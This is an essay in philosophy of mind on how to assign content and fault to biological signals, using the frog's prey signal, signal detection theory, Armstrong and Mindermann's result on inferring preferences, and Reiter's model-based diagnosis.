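Manolo Martínez has pointed out that low and high contents each maximise something different. When the signal occurs, something small, dark and moving is more likely to be present than food is, so a signal with low content is true more often. A true signal with high content is worth more to the frog, because it means that food is present and not just a pellet. With low content, the visual system is not at fault for nearly all the frog's failures, and we must explain them in some other way, whereas with high content many of them are due to false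 signals.

### Millikan's condition

Millikan's way of choosing starts from the system that uses the signal. For the frog, it goes as follows:

1. Find the consumer of the signal. In the frog this is the prey-catching system.
2. Find the consumer's function. Prey-catching systems spread because they provided frogs with food, so that is what they are for.
3. Consider the past occasions on which they provided food in the way that explains their spread.
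4. Ask what the signals had to match on those occasions for the catch to succeed. The match must be systematic, so that a signal for one place and time goes with something at that place and time, and a different signal with something elsewhere or later.
5. Whatever the signal had to match is its content.

The signal's content is that there is frog food at that place and time. A signal set off by a pellet is therefore false, even though nothing in the frog's eyes or brain is damaged. This also explains why the content is distal, meaning that the signal is about the food rather than the light or the retinal image, since neither of those has ever nourished frogs.

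The method needs some limits, because past catches also depended on enough oxygen in the air and on gravity of about its present strength, and the signal's content surely includes neither. A common answer is that the content includes only conditions specific to the signal. This excludes oxygen and gravity, which are present whether or not the frog signals.

This answer doesn't exclude the dangers that come with a particular fly, such as an infection it carries or a crow standing nearby. Neander argued that if content consists of whatever successful catches required, the frog's signal must mean something like "uninfected food with no crow near it". She made the same objection about the male hoverfly, which on Millikan's account would misrepresent a female if she was infertile or if a bat was about to eat her.

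This objection matters for deciding which part is at fault. If the frog's signal means that there is food and no crow, then a frog that catches a fly and is eaten by a crow has made a visual error. Almost any misfortune that followed a snap would count as a failure of perception, so we could not use the theory to tell one part's failures from another's.

Millikan replied that the producer's function also limits the content. The frog's visual system could have the function of signalling uninfected, crow-free food only if something that reaches the eye carried that information, and nothing does. Martínez disputes this reply, arguing that producers can detect such specific conditions in the relevant sense of "detect". The reply also makes content depend partly on what the visual system is sensitive to, and Neander's own theory relies on these sensitivities much more heavily.

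### Neander's condition

Neander's later theory, which covers only the states of sensory and perceptual systems, starts from what the producer responds to. To respond to something, in her sense, is to be caused by it to do something else. A state R of a visual system has the content "C is present" if it meets two conditions:

1. Selection favoured the system for producing R in response to C.
2. If selection also favoured the system for producing R in response to something nearer in the causal chain, such as light reflected from C, this was because responding to the nearer thing was a means of responding to C, and not the other way round.

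(Neander's full account also requires the similarities among a system's states to mirror similarities among the things they represent.)

The frog's visual system reacts to a thing's size, darkness and movement. It doesn't react to food value, so selection can't have favoured it for doing so. The signal therefore means that something small, dark and moving is present, which is true when the thing is a pellet in flight.

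The frog still goes without a meal, although its tongue worked properly and struck the thing that the signal located. On Neander's theory, the frog acted on a true signal in surroundings where a small, dark, moving thing was not food. The prey-catching system therefore failed to provide food even though no part of the frog was damaged or received false information.

Neander's theory does allow the frog to misrepresent its prey, although some philosophers objected that it doesn't. A frog with damage to the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even its own limbs. Its signal is false on both Neander's account and Millikan's, because a hand is neither a small, dark thing nor food. Neander's theory also seems to allow healthy perceivers to be wrong, as when colour contrast makes something look red that isn't.

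Neander argued that a healthy frog's visual system makes no error when the frog snaps at a pellet. The system is operating as designed, and she found it strange to say that such a system is in error. She accepted that people often misrepresent things when nothing in them is malfunctioning, but attributed this to learning and inference, since sound reasoning can lead to a false conclusion. The frog, however, is presumably hard-wired to respond to small, dark, moving things.

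David Papineau, the philosopher who wrote *Teleosemantics*, thinks Neander was wrong to assume that a trait in a healthy animal cannot malfunction just because the environment is unhelpful. He uses "malfunction" broadly, to include a sound part that fails in bad surroundings. If the word covers only defective parts, Neander is right that the frog's visual system isn't malfunctioning, but it doesn't follow that its signal is true. A signal can be false because of the surroundings, as with the woman who sees ten steps instead of twelve. It's unclear why this should be possible only for creatures that learn, and Neander's later treatment of colour illusions suggests that it isn't limited to them.

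Neander's second condition is also meant to keep the content from being too low, by stopping the frog's signal from meaning "such-and-such light is striking the retina". Several critics doubt that this condition is consistent with the rest of her theory. Another criticism is that people judge distance partly from visual cues that have a statistical but not a causal connection with distance, so a theory that requires content to be a cause may imply that they can't see distance at all. If so, a person who misjudges a gap can't be said to have misperceived the distance.

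### Papineau and a part's own job

Papineau's condition resembles Millikan's, but he is more careful about which result counts as the consumer's purpose. In *Teleosemantics* he describes a consumer whose purpose is to achieve some end E, and which responds to a representation R with behaviour B. R represents the condition C that ensures B will achieve E. If the end is to survive and breed, C will be enormously complicated, so the account depends on choosing a suitable end.

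Papineau's earlier paper *Is Representation Rife?* borrows from Neander a way of choosing among a part's functions. Each part of an animal has a series of functions, but it can fail to perform one of them without malfunctioning. The lungs, for example, are there partly to get oxygen to the muscles, but the muscles may go short of oxygen because of a fault elsewhere. The function that belongs to the lungs in particular is the one whose failure would be the lungs' own fault. *Teleosemantics* calls this a part's specific function and defines it as the most immediate effect the part is supposed to have once we have divided the larger system into its parts. The heart's specific function is to pump blood.

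On this view, the specific function of the prey-catching system is to catch flying insects. The system has done its job once it catches one, even if the frog can't swallow or digest it. The signal therefore means there is a flying insect in a certain direction. It is false when the frog is responding to a pellet, but not when the frog catches a fly and can't swallow it.

Papineau argues that the signal belongs to the catching part, rather than to a larger system for filling the stomach, where it would mean "stomach filler". The larger system consists of a catching part and a swallowing part, and we can describe how these fit together without mentioning the signal. We need to mention the signal only when we analyse the catching part into its own components. In *Is Representation Rife?* he had accepted the objection that the signal could equally belong to the larger system, and concluded that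 states simpler than beliefs and desires have content only relative to whichever system we are considering.

On Papineau's account, we settle what each part is responsible for before we settle what its signals mean. We first use general knowledge about what catching, swallowing and digesting systems do to decide what counts as the catching system's own failure. This fixes the content of the signal, and we can then use that content to determine whether a particular failure began with a false signal or after it. This isn't circular, because the content is used only to explain particular failures, not to decide what each part is responsible for. The method works only if the first step gives a definite answer, and Bergman doubts that it does. No other system in the frog has the job of making sure that its prey isn't poisonous, so he sees no clear reason why the prey-catching system's function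 should be to catch flying insects rather than non-poisonous flying insects.

The method works better for a visual system with several stages. Papineau describes mechanisms that detect edges and pass signals to other mechanisms, which build representations of whole objects. The signals mean "edge" because the object-building mechanisms treat them as edges. If a sharp shadow sets off an edge detector and a person sees a step where there is none, the first false signal came from the edge detector. The mechanism that represented the step worked properly on the signals it received.

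It also works better for creatures with desires. A desire for ice cream aims at ice cream, not at whatever benefit ice cream once brought. If you go to the fridge because you want some, you believe that it contains ice cream, even if you are forgetful and the belief comes from what the fridge used to contain. That belief is false if the fridge is empty, but not if the ice cream gives you a stomach ache. If frogs had a specific desire to catch flies, their signals would have equally specific contents. Frogs don't seem to have such a desire, because separate channels of visual information guide their prey-catching, obstacle avoidance and escape from looming threats.

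### The kimu and the red flag

In 1992 Paul Pietroski used an imaginary creature, the kimu, to object to theories like Millikan's. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives one of them a mechanism that produces a brain state, B, in response to red. Kimu with this mechanism enjoy B, and every morning they climb the nearest hill to look at the red sunrise or red flowers. The snorf, their only predators, hunt in the valley at dawn. Kimu that climb the hill escape the snorf, so the mutation spreads.

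Pietroski holds that state B means "red". On Millikan's theory it means something like "no snorf here", because the climbers succeeded by going where there were no snorf. Pietroski points out that if someone plants a red flag in a crowd of snorf, the kimu will eagerly walk up to it. A kimu alive today may never have met a snorf and might not recognise one.

Suppose a kimu goes to the flag and the snorf kill it. If B means "red", the kimu saw correctly and died because it liked red. If B means "no snorf here", its visual system gave a false signal and it behaved sensibly, given that signal. Someone who wanted to save the kimu would probably say that its liking for red had become dangerous, which fits Pietroski's description better.

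Millikan accepts that B means that there are fewer snorf this way. She argues that a state need not represent what causes it. For example, a tortoise can think that there is food in some direction, although nobody can see that a thing is nutritious. The philosopher Carolyn Price defends Millikan's reading because avoiding predators is a better reason to climb a hill than seeing something red. One can answer that wanting to see red is reason enough, and that the purpose of describing an animal's states may not be to make it look reasonable.

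Papineau's reply is the most useful, because it identifies an assumption in the story. If the kimu's sensitivity to red does nothing except get them up the hill, he sees nothing odd in saying that B represents safety from predators. Pietroski's readers probably imagine that the sensitivity does more, such as helping the kimu find apples or avoid blood. In that case B has to suit all these activities and may well represent red. So learning what else B is used for can change the verdict about the flag, even if we learn nothing new about the eye.

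### Comparing the verdicts

The table applies the three accounts to six cases. Each entry shows whether the signal is true or false, then where things first went wrong.

| Case | Millikan | Neander | Papineau |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bar magnet leads the bacterium upwards | False: the sensor's signal | True, if it concerns the field at that spot: the use of the signal in these surroundings | False: the sensor's signal |
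| A healthy frog snaps at a pellet | False: the visual signal | True: the use of the signal in these surroundings | False: the visual signal |
| A frog catches a fly but cannot swallow it | True: the swallowing mechanism | True: the swallowing mechanism | True: the swallowing mechanism |
| A brain-damaged frog snaps at a hand | False: the damaged visual system | False: the damaged visual system | False: the damaged visual system |
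| A brain-damaged frog snaps at a fly at rest | True, but from a damaged visual system | False: the damaged visual system | True, but from a damaged visual system |
| A kimu walks up to a red flag among snorf | False: the visual signal | True: the use of the signal in these surroundings | False if red guides only this behaviour; probably true if it guides many |

The bacterium's entry under Neander is the least certain, since a bacterium may not have a sensory system in her sense. The fly at rest is an invented example of a case Bergman describes, in which an animal's signal occurs without its usual trigger but the benefit is still present. A healthy frog ignores a fly that isn't moving. If damage made a frog signal in response to a motionless fly, Neander would have to call the signal false and the meal lucky, but Millikan could call the signal true.

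The accounts agree in every row about which parts are damaged. They also agree about the signal when a hand sets it off or when the problem occurs in the throat. They disagree about the signal when the usual trigger is present without the benefit, or the benefit is present without the usual trigger. Most errors by healthy animals are of this kind.

### Fit with the science of vision

One way to choose between the accounts is to ask which content scientists need when they explain how the animal sees. Neander argued for "small, dark, moving" on this basis. Peter Schulte's *How Frogs See the World* (2012) proposes the same kind of test in place of appeals to intuition, and concludes that Millikan's theory fails the test because it includes being frog food in the content of the frog's signal and omits being small, dark and moving.

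Mainstream theories of perception support this, because they hold that vision represents a thing's surface features first and any deeper property that matters for survival only afterwards. On Millikan's account, by contrast, a frog can represent food without representing anything about how the food looks.

The test suits anyone who wants to know how an eye works, but it favours low content partly because it starts from that question. Research on vision explains how light from an object leads to a signal, and the object's food value plays no part in that process. Someone else might want to know why frogs are starving in a pond full of floating seeds. A good answer to that question might be "their signals usually mean food, but here they are usually false".

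### Explaining success and failure

In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), Nicholas Shea argues that we attribute representations to a system because correct representation explains why its behaviour succeeds and misrepresentation explains why it fails. He looks for three features that tend to occur together. First, the system produces some outcome robustly, meaning in response to different inputs and in different conditions. Second, selection, learning or a contribution to survival has stabilised that outcome. Third, the system's internal states have some relation to the world that it can exploit, such as a reliable correlation. A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes doesn't meet the first requirement, but one that also closes them when the light changes barely meets it.

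In the frog's case, this test seems to favour a fairly high content, such as "fly". The frog got a meal because there was a fly where its signal located one, and it got nothing from the pellet because the pellet wasn't a fly. "Small, dark, moving" explains the failure less directly, since we have to add that the pellet was not food.

However, the test doesn't settle how specific the content should be. Bergman notes that the frog's snap makes even more sense if the signal means "non-poisonous fly", which most people find too specific. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of whether Shea's theory has the same difficulty here as Millikan's. Bergman counts Shea among the philosophers who have suggested that some contents may really be indeterminate.

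Shea doesn't assume that a system divides into producers and consumers, because he wants his theory to cover highly interconnected systems that can't be separated cleanly into parts. But a false representation in such a system may not belong to any one part. We could then say that the system failed because it misrepresented something, though not whether its seeing or its acting was at fault.

### Artiga's solution

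Artiga's *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* uses the dragonfly to distinguish two kinds of indeterminacy. Certain dragonfly neurons fire only when a target about one or two degrees across moves in a particular direction through the right part of the visual field. Their firing makes the dragonfly fly off on a course that catches prey about 95 per cent of the time. Artiga assumes for simplicity that dragonflies eat only mosquitoes.

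Horizontal indeterminacy concerns different points along the causal path, such as the mosquito and the pattern of light it casts on the dragonfly's retina. Vertical indeterminacy concerns different properties of the same thing, since the mosquito is black, small, nutritious and free of poison. Artiga thinks Millikan's theory solves the horizontal problem, because the dragonfly's motor system needed mosquitoes and not patterns of light. But the theory doesn't solve the vertical problem. The catch would have been useless if the mosquito had lacked nutrients or been poisonous, so being nutritious and being free of poison both belong in an explanation of past success.

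We could say that the signal represents all these properties together. Nicholas Agar proposed something similar for the frog, whose signal would then mean "small, dark, moving frog food". Artiga replies that including everything that mattered makes the content absurdly long. Neander used the example of a theory on which every mental state means that today is Tuesday to make the point that a single content isn't enough, because it also has to be plausible.

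Artiga's own solution combines Millikan's theory with an idea from Martínez, who proposed that the frog's signal represents the natural kind that explains why its prey's properties usually occur together. The prey are small and dark, move in a certain way, and are good to eat because they are flies. On Artiga's view too, the signal means that a fly is there, so it is false when a pellet triggers it. If the frog catches a poisoned fly, the signal is still true, and the harm comes from the unusual fly.

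These verdicts have the advantage of being the ones most people would give before reading any philosophy. But frogs also snap at worms. If the signal means "fly", a frog that catches a worm and thrives on it has misrepresented the worm. Artiga extends his account to representations that don't refer to natural kinds, and the account may need that extension to handle the frog's signal.

### Can the frog's signal have more than one content?

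Millikan returns to the example in *Teleosemantics and the Frogs* (2024). She objects to the idea that teleosemantics is plausible only if it gives a determinate answer about the frog, and complains that the large literature on the question has passed on confusions about how the theory works. Withrington (2024) still attempts an answer in *Frogs recognize prey*, using a "causal-behavioral" version of teleosemantics.

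Bergman thinks the argument has gone on so long because there is no single right answer. Philosophers who try to specify the content of the frog's signal have to test their theories against some prior idea of what that content is, and they don't share one. Some expect content to make sense of the animal's behaviour, which favours high content, while others expect it to reflect what the animal can tell apart, which favours low content. Bergman knows of no neutral way to weigh these expectations against each other. He suggests that both sides are describing real properties of the signal and arguing over which to call "the content".

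This kind of indeterminacy has limits. Nobody thinks the frog's signal means there is a helicopter in the distance. Bergman compares the signal with a vague word such as "bald", which has borderline cases but plainly doesn't apply to a man with a full head of hair. He imagines a sentence that is indeterminate between "there is a fly over there" and "there is a small, dark, moving thing over there". A talking frog that heard this sentence could still use it.

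Bergman (2024), in *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, now doubts that vagueness and indeterminate content are the same phenomenon, but he still defends indeterminate content. He argues that an indeterminate theory can do what we expect of any theory of content, which includes setting standards that a representation can violate. The frog's signal is subject to several standards because the success of the frog's ancestors depended on several conditions, and a given signal can meet one standard and violate another. Collier (2018), in *Seeing Past Causes*, similarly defends a form of informational teleosemantics, and argues that when it assigns several contents to a state, those contents serve different explanatory aims.

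Artiga finds this hard to accept. He argues that if the dragonfly's neurons have no determinate content, the same may be true of many states in human brains below the level of conscious thought, and our best theories in cognitive science seem to need determinate contents for those states. Bergman's defence covers beliefs and other states that take part in reasoning. He argues that their inferential connections make their contents determinate, even if the contents of simpler states are not. That would give determinate content to the woman's conclusion that there are ten steps, but perhaps not to each stage of the visual processing that led to it.

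### Assigning fault when content is indeterminate

If Bergman is right, there is no single answer to whether the frog's visual system made an error in the case of the pellet. The signal was correct by the standard of "small, dark, moving" and incorrect by the standard of "food". Someone who simply blames the visual system has chosen the "food" standard without saying so. It would be just as arbitrary to say that the visual system was right and the error came later.

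Many other verdicts would still hold. We can treat a signal as definitely false if it is false on every reasonable candidate for its content, and definitely true if it is true on every one. The brain-damaged frog's signal about the hand is then definitely false. When a wholesome fly sticks in the frog's throat, the signal about the fly was definitely true, so the error came later. We also don't need to know whether the frog's signal means "fly" or "food" to see that a damaged thalamus is not doing its job.

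We can also ask what would have prevented the loss. The frog would have ignored the pellet if its eyes had distinguished pellets from flies. It would also have ignored it if its prey-catching system had waited for another sign of food, such as a smell, before firing the tongue. The frog would have been fed if the pellet had been a fly. All three statements can be true whatever the signal means, so an engineer improving the frog could choose between the first two remedies by cost without deciding the signal's content.

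For the bacterium, too, we can say that the sensor followed the field at that spot, that the field no longer led to oxygen-free water, and that the machinery followed the sensor. This describes everything that happened without identifying which part was at fault. If the content of the sensor's signal is indeterminate, there may be no fact about which part was.

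## What behaviour alone can and cannot show

One has to know something about the inside of a frog to say that its eyes work properly and that its tongue strikes where the signal directs it. Investigators often know only what a system did and in what circumstances. Signal detection theory, a theorem about inferring goals and a logical theory of fault-finding show how much they can infer from such a record. Each gives a definite answer only by assuming something the record doesn't contain.

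### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory covers decisions between two possibilities on noisy evidence, such as when an animal must decide whether a rustle in the grass means a predator is near. As Landy explains in *Signal Detection Theory*, the theory assumes that all the evidence combines into a single number, x, which is higher on average when the predator is there. In the standard version, x follows one bell curve when there is a predator and another when there isn't, and the two curves have the same spread. The animal flees if x is above a cut-off, the criterion c. Its sensitivity, d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the averages of the two curves divided by their spread.

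Fleeing from a real predator is a hit, staying put when one is present is a miss, and fleeing from nothing is a false alarm. Lowering the criterion increases both hits and false alarms. Getting more hits without more false alarms requires a higher d′.

Behaviour is enough to estimate both c and d′, because it provides two rates and the theory has two unknowns. Let z(p) be the point on a standard bell curve with a proportion p of the area below it. Then c = −z(false-alarm rate), measured from the average of the no-predator curve, and d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate). So behaviour can show whether an animal that runs from everything hears badly or just runs on little evidence. Its accuracy alone would not show this, since accuracy depends on both quantities, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Signal Detection Theory* points out.

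### The cheapest criterion

Suppose a miss costs M, a false alarm costs F, and correct decisions cost nothing. Let P(S) be the probability that a predator is present before the animal hears anything, and P(N) the probability that none is. Landy derives the best criterion for any set of payoffs. With these costs, the steps are:

1. Given evidence x, fleeing costs F × P(N|x) on average, and staying costs M × P(S|x).
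2. Fleeing is therefore cheaper when P(S|x) / P(N|x) is greater than F / M.
3. By Bayes' rule, P(S|x) / P(N|x) equals P(S) / P(N) multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the height of the predator curve at x divided by the height of the no-predator curve. So fleeing is cheaper when the likelihood ratio exceeds β = [P(N) / P(S)] × [F / M].
4. For bell curves with averages 0 and d′ and a spread of 1, the likelihood ratio is exp(d′x − d′²/2).
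5. Taking logarithms and solving for x gives the cheapest criterion: c = d′/2 + (ln β)/d′.

Suppose an animal has a d′ of 2 and lives where 5% of rustles come from a predator. A miss is 100 times as harmful as a false alarm, which loses the animal a mouthful or two of food. Then β = (0.95/0.05) × (1/100) = 0.19, its natural logarithm is about −1.66, and the criterion that minimises expected harm is 1 − 0.83, or about 0.17. By step 2, this amounts to fleeing whenever the chance of a predator is greater than 1 in 101.

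The table compares this criterion with two others. A criterion of 1 lies where the two curves cross, so the animal flees whenever the evidence is more probable when a predator is present than when none is. A criterion of 2.47 maximizes the share of correct decisions.

| Criterion | Hits | False alarms | Alarms that are true | Correct decisions | Average cost per rustle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
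| 0.17 | 97% | 43% | 11% | 59% | 0.58 |
| 1 | 84% | 16% | 22% | 84% | 0.94 |
| 2.47 | 32% | 0.7% | 71% | 96% | 3.41 |

The least accurate of these detectors works best. The most accurate misses two predators in three, which makes it the worst. An animal that fled from every rustle would be right only 5% of the time, but its loss would be 0.95, hardly more than with the criterion set at 1.

### A detector that is usually wrong

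Nearly nine in ten of the best detector's alarms are false, though no part of it is malfunctioning. If selection set the criterion, it favoured the setting whose errors did the least harm overall, and that setting produces mostly false alarms. When avoiding one kind of error matters much more than avoiding the other, a sound detector can be wrong most of the time. Peter Godfrey-Smith's "Signal, Decision, Action" (1991) is the usual reference for this point in debates about mental content.

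Real animals seem to have error rates like this. According to The Conversation's *Why prey animals often see threats where there are none*, more than half of the anti-predator responses of greylag goose flocks occur when no predator is nearby. That figure isn't evidence of a fault in the geese, but it doesn't show that their criterion is the best one for their surroundings either.

A fault can therefore make a detector more accurate. If an injury moved the animal's criterion from 0.17 to 1, its share of correct decisions would rise from 59% to 84%, and an observer who counted only correct decisions would record an improvement. But the harm from its errors would also rise by more than half. To recognise the change as a fault, the observer would have to know what the alarm is for and how harmful each kind of error is, which a count of right and wrong responses does not show.

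Low sensitivity needn't be a fault either. *The signal detection model* (1996), a chapter of Godfrey-Smith's book *Complexity and the Function of Mind in Nature*, treats the reliability of a cue as something organisms can shape, and allows for the resources needed by the machinery that uses it. On that approach, an animal might have mediocre hearing because better ears would use more resources than they saved.

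These numbers are awkward for Dretske's theory that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. Indication in his strict sense requires a probability of one, but the probability of a predator given an alarm is only 0.11 here. If the ancestors' alarms were no better, they never indicated predators, so selection can't have favoured them for doing so. In *Indication and adaptation* (1992), Godfrey-Smith argued that Dretske's attempt to combine reliable correlation with biological function fails, though in a way that points towards a better theory. Millikan's account handles this case as easily as the beavers' false alarms. In *Semantics, teleological (teleosemantics)* (1998), Godfrey-Smith counts the ability to explain unreliable representation among the advantages of teleological theories.

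### What the two numbers leave open

In the formula for the optimal criterion, the logarithm of β is the sum of two terms, one for how common predators are and one for how bad each kind of error is. Behaviour reveals only the sum. An animal with a criterion of 0.17 may correctly expect a predator behind 5% of rustles and care a hundred times more about misses than about false alarms, which makes β equal to 0.19. Or it may wrongly expect a predator behind 84% of rustles and care about both errors equally, which gives the same β. Both animals flee on exactly the same occasions, but only the second is wrong about how common predators are.

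We also can't tell from the two numbers whether a fault is in the producer or the consumer. Suppose damage to an animal's ear adds 0.83 to every value of x, while the part that decides whether to flee keeps its criterion at 1. That animal flees on the same occasions as one with an undamaged ear and a criterion of 0.17. Landy notes that shifting or rescaling the whole evidence scale leaves the response rates unchanged, which is why the theory can fix the zero and the unit by convention.

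A fall in d′ is similarly ambiguous. It drops from 2 to 1 if fog or distance halves the difference a predator makes to the evidence, or if the noise doubles. The extra noise might come from the surroundings or from the animal's own nerves. An experimenter can rule out fog by controlling the stimulus, but not from the record of responses alone.

The formula also rests on the assumption that each decision is separate, with costs that don't depend on what comes next. On that assumption, animals should respond more readily to signs of danger where predators are more common. *The erroneous signals of detection theory* (2017) uses analytical and computational models to show that the opposite can hold when the probability of danger also bears on later decisions, so that more predators make prey less responsive to the same cue. A rough explanation is that an animal that bolted at every rustle in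 a place that was always dangerous would never eat. An observer who relied on the standard formula might therefore mistake a well-adjusted animal for a reckless one.

### Goals and planning

The animal that expects too many predators and the one that dreads missing one illustrate a more general problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone can't determine both what an agent wants and how it goes about getting it. They study inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers people's preferences by watching what they do.

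Armstrong and Mindermann describe an agent by a reward function and a planner. The reward function, R, assigns a value to each action in each state of the world. The planner, p, is whatever turns a reward function into behaviour, and it includes all of the agent's skill, bias, forgetfulness and false belief. The resulting behaviour is a policy, π, which specifies what the agent does in every state. A planner and a reward function are compatible with the policy if p(R) = π. To make the observer's task as easy as possible, Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy and how the environment works, so further watching could add nothing.

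Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy when given that reward function. The proof uses a planner that produces the policy whatever the reward function is. So behaviour alone doesn't rule out any set of goals.

A planner that ignores its goals is hardly a serious hypothesis about an animal, but more natural examples have the same structure. In one, a rat is in a maze with two arms. A green lamp always marks the arm with food, and a red lamp always marks the arm with an electric shock. The rat runs to the red lamp every time.

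| | Rat with a false belief | Rat with odd goals |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the red lamp to mark | Food (false) | A shock (true) |
| Value of food | +1 | −1 |
| Value of a shock | −1 | +1 |
| Expected value of the red arm | +1 | +1 |
| Expected value of the green arm | −1 | −1 |
| Choice | Red | Red |

The first rat acts sensibly on a misrepresentation of the maze, while the second represents the maze correctly but wants something that will hurt it. Correcting the first rat's belief would help it, but it isn't clear what would count as helping the second.

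If the first rat learned sensibly from experience, the rats would soon behave differently, because a few shocks would teach it which lamp was which. But how a rat learns is part of its planner, and a rat that wants food but never learns would keep choosing red. Armstrong and Mindermann's framework covers this case, since the agent's whole history can be part of its state.

This problem is worse than the ambiguities researchers already knew about. Doubling all of an agent's values doesn't change its behaviour, but that ambiguity is harmless because the order of its preferences stays the same. A single environment may not reveal all of an agent's preferences, but watching a perfectly rational agent in enough different environments resolves this. When we don't know how rational the agent is, watching it in more environments may not help.

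### Why simplicity does not settle it

Countless theories fit any body of data, and scientists usually cope by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this doesn't work here. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object, and they construct three explanations of a policy that are about as short as any explanation can be:

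- The agent wants nothing, and its planner produces π regardless.
- The agent values doing whatever π prescribes, and its planner always picks the action with the highest immediate value.
- The agent disvalues doing whatever π prescribes, and its planner always picks the action with the lowest immediate value.

Any explanation of the policy contains enough information to generate the policy, and these three add almost nothing to it. The explanation we would recognise as right must include much more. For example, thinking of an irrelevant number changes how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A correct account of someone's planner would have to specify how strong such effects are in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue qualitatively that the correct account is longer than the absurd ones. They leave this as a conjecture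 because formally defining a "reasonable" explanation would probably already solve the problem.

A further result doesn't depend on the conjecture. If both halves of the correct account are reversed, so that the agent has the opposite goals and a planner that pursues the opposite of its goals, the behaviour is the same and the description is only slightly longer or shorter. Even a small difference in length can matter, because a simplicity prior usually halves the probability of an explanation for each extra bit. Ten bits would favour the shorter version by about a thousand to one. But the version that is shorter in the chosen programming language needn't be the true one.

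A helper that assumed the wrong goals could do great damage. Armstrong and Mindermann quantify this risk using a result from Everitt and colleagues. For every policy the helper could adopt, there is some reward function on which it falls short of the best possible result by at least half the largest shortfall any policy could have on any reward function.

### Which assumptions restore an answer

People judge each other's goals and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that nobody could have learnt them from behaviour alone. They call these normative assumptions.

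The most common such assumption in machine learning is that agents are noisily rational, so that the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its value. The odds of choosing one arm of the maze over the other are then e raised to the difference in their values. If a rat chooses red 88 times in 100, the odds are about 7 to 1, and red must be worth about 2 more than green. The assumption gives a definite answer because it excludes any planner that reliably aims at the wrong thing. But the rat with the false belief does reliably aim at the wrong thing, so the assumption wrongly implies that it likes shocks. Armstrong and Mindermann report that Evans and colleagues found failures of this kind in inferences about people, whose errors are systematic and not just noise.

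Evans and colleagues responded by building particular biases into the model, such as short-sighted planning and a disproportionate preference for immediate rewards, and inferring a person's biases and preferences together. Cundy and Filan added the biases that come from planning in a hierarchy of subgoals. This approach helps if the model includes the person's actual bias. *Inferring reward functions from demonstrators with unknown biases*, a 2019 conference submission, takes a less restrictive approach. It starts with a flexible model of a noisily rational planner and lets it adapt to an agent that errs systematically. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a promising first try, but it still requires assuming that the agent is not too far from rational.

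Another solution is to establish the goals independently of the behaviour. An experimenter who has kept a rat from eating for a day can reasonably assume that it wants food, and its persistent choice of red then counts as evidence of a false belief or a failure to learn. For simple animals, natural selection can also establish the goal, since a frog's prey-catching system is for getting food whatever a particular frog does. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a version of this idea for people, in which an apparent bias might turn out to be rational in our ancestors' environments. They object that this approach would be extremely hard to carry out, and that people's goals are certainly not the same as evolution's.

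The theorem is about policies, so it does not limit what someone might learn by looking inside an agent. But an investigator who found an internal state that seems to encode a goal would still have to show that the rest of the system uses it as a goal.

### Finding faults from a description

Engineers have an advantage over the rat's observer because they usually know what each part of a system should do. Reiter (1987), in *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, showed how to reason from this knowledge when a system misbehaves. His method, model-based diagnosis, requires a list of components, an observation, and a description of how the components are connected and what each one does unless it is abnormal.

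A diagnosis is a minimal set of components such that, if they are abnormal and all the others are normal, the description of the system is consistent with the observation. The set is minimal if no component can be dropped from it without losing this consistency. Two diagnoses of the same failure can therefore differ in size.

Take an automated car with three components in a chain:

- The sensor, if normal, outputs 1 exactly when there is an obstacle ahead.
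- The classifier, if normal, outputs "obstacle" exactly when it receives a 1.
- The controller, if normal, brakes exactly when it receives "obstacle".

The car doesn't brake for an obstacle ahead. If its sensor, classifier and controller were all normal, it would have braked, so at least one is abnormal. Reiter calls a set of components that can't all be normal a conflict set. Assuming that any one of the three is abnormal is enough to restore consistency with what the car did, so there are three diagnoses, one for each component. We can't tell from this behaviour alone which diagnosis is right.

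Now give the car a warning light on the dashboard which, if normal, comes on exactly when the classifier outputs "obstacle". The light is a second consumer of the same signal. Reiter proved that the diagnoses are exactly the minimal sets that include at least one member of every conflict set, a property that *How should I compute my candidates?* (2022) restates for minimal conflict sets. (His procedure for finding them was slightly wrong and could miss some, as Greiner, Smith and Wilkerson showed in a correction, but the theorem stands.)

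| What happens with an obstacle ahead | Minimal conflict sets | Diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| No braking; the car has no light | Sensor, classifier, controller | Sensor; classifier; controller |
| No braking; the light comes on | Sensor, classifier, controller; and controller, light | Controller; sensor and light; classifier and light |
| No braking; the light stays off | Sensor, classifier, controller; and sensor, classifier, light | Sensor; classifier; controller and light |

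If only one part is faulty, that part must be the controller if the light comes on, and either the sensor or the classifier if the light stays off. So when two parts act on the same signal, behaviour can help to locate a fault without anyone looking inside the system.

The preference for single faults is an extra assumption. Reiter justifies it by assuming that components fail independently. If each one fails once in a thousand trips, a given pair will fail together about once in a million. But a leak that soaked both the controller and the light could disable them together, and then the pair might be the more likely diagnosis. Someone who knows of such a link can add it to the description.

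### Which measurement to make next

If the light stays off, the sensor's output shows which of the two possible single faults has occurred. If the output is 0, the sensor is at fault. If it is 1, the sensor has correctly detected the obstacle, so the classifier is at fault. For the car without a light, where three single faults are possible, it helps to check the classifier's output first. If it is "obstacle", the controller is at fault. Otherwise, the sensor's output shows which of the other two parts is at fault.

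Reiter proved that if every current diagnosis predicts whether a measurement will show a given result, the single-fault diagnoses that survive the measurement are exactly those that predicted correctly. One can therefore find a single fault in a chain of eight components with three measurements, each taken at the middle of the remaining candidates.

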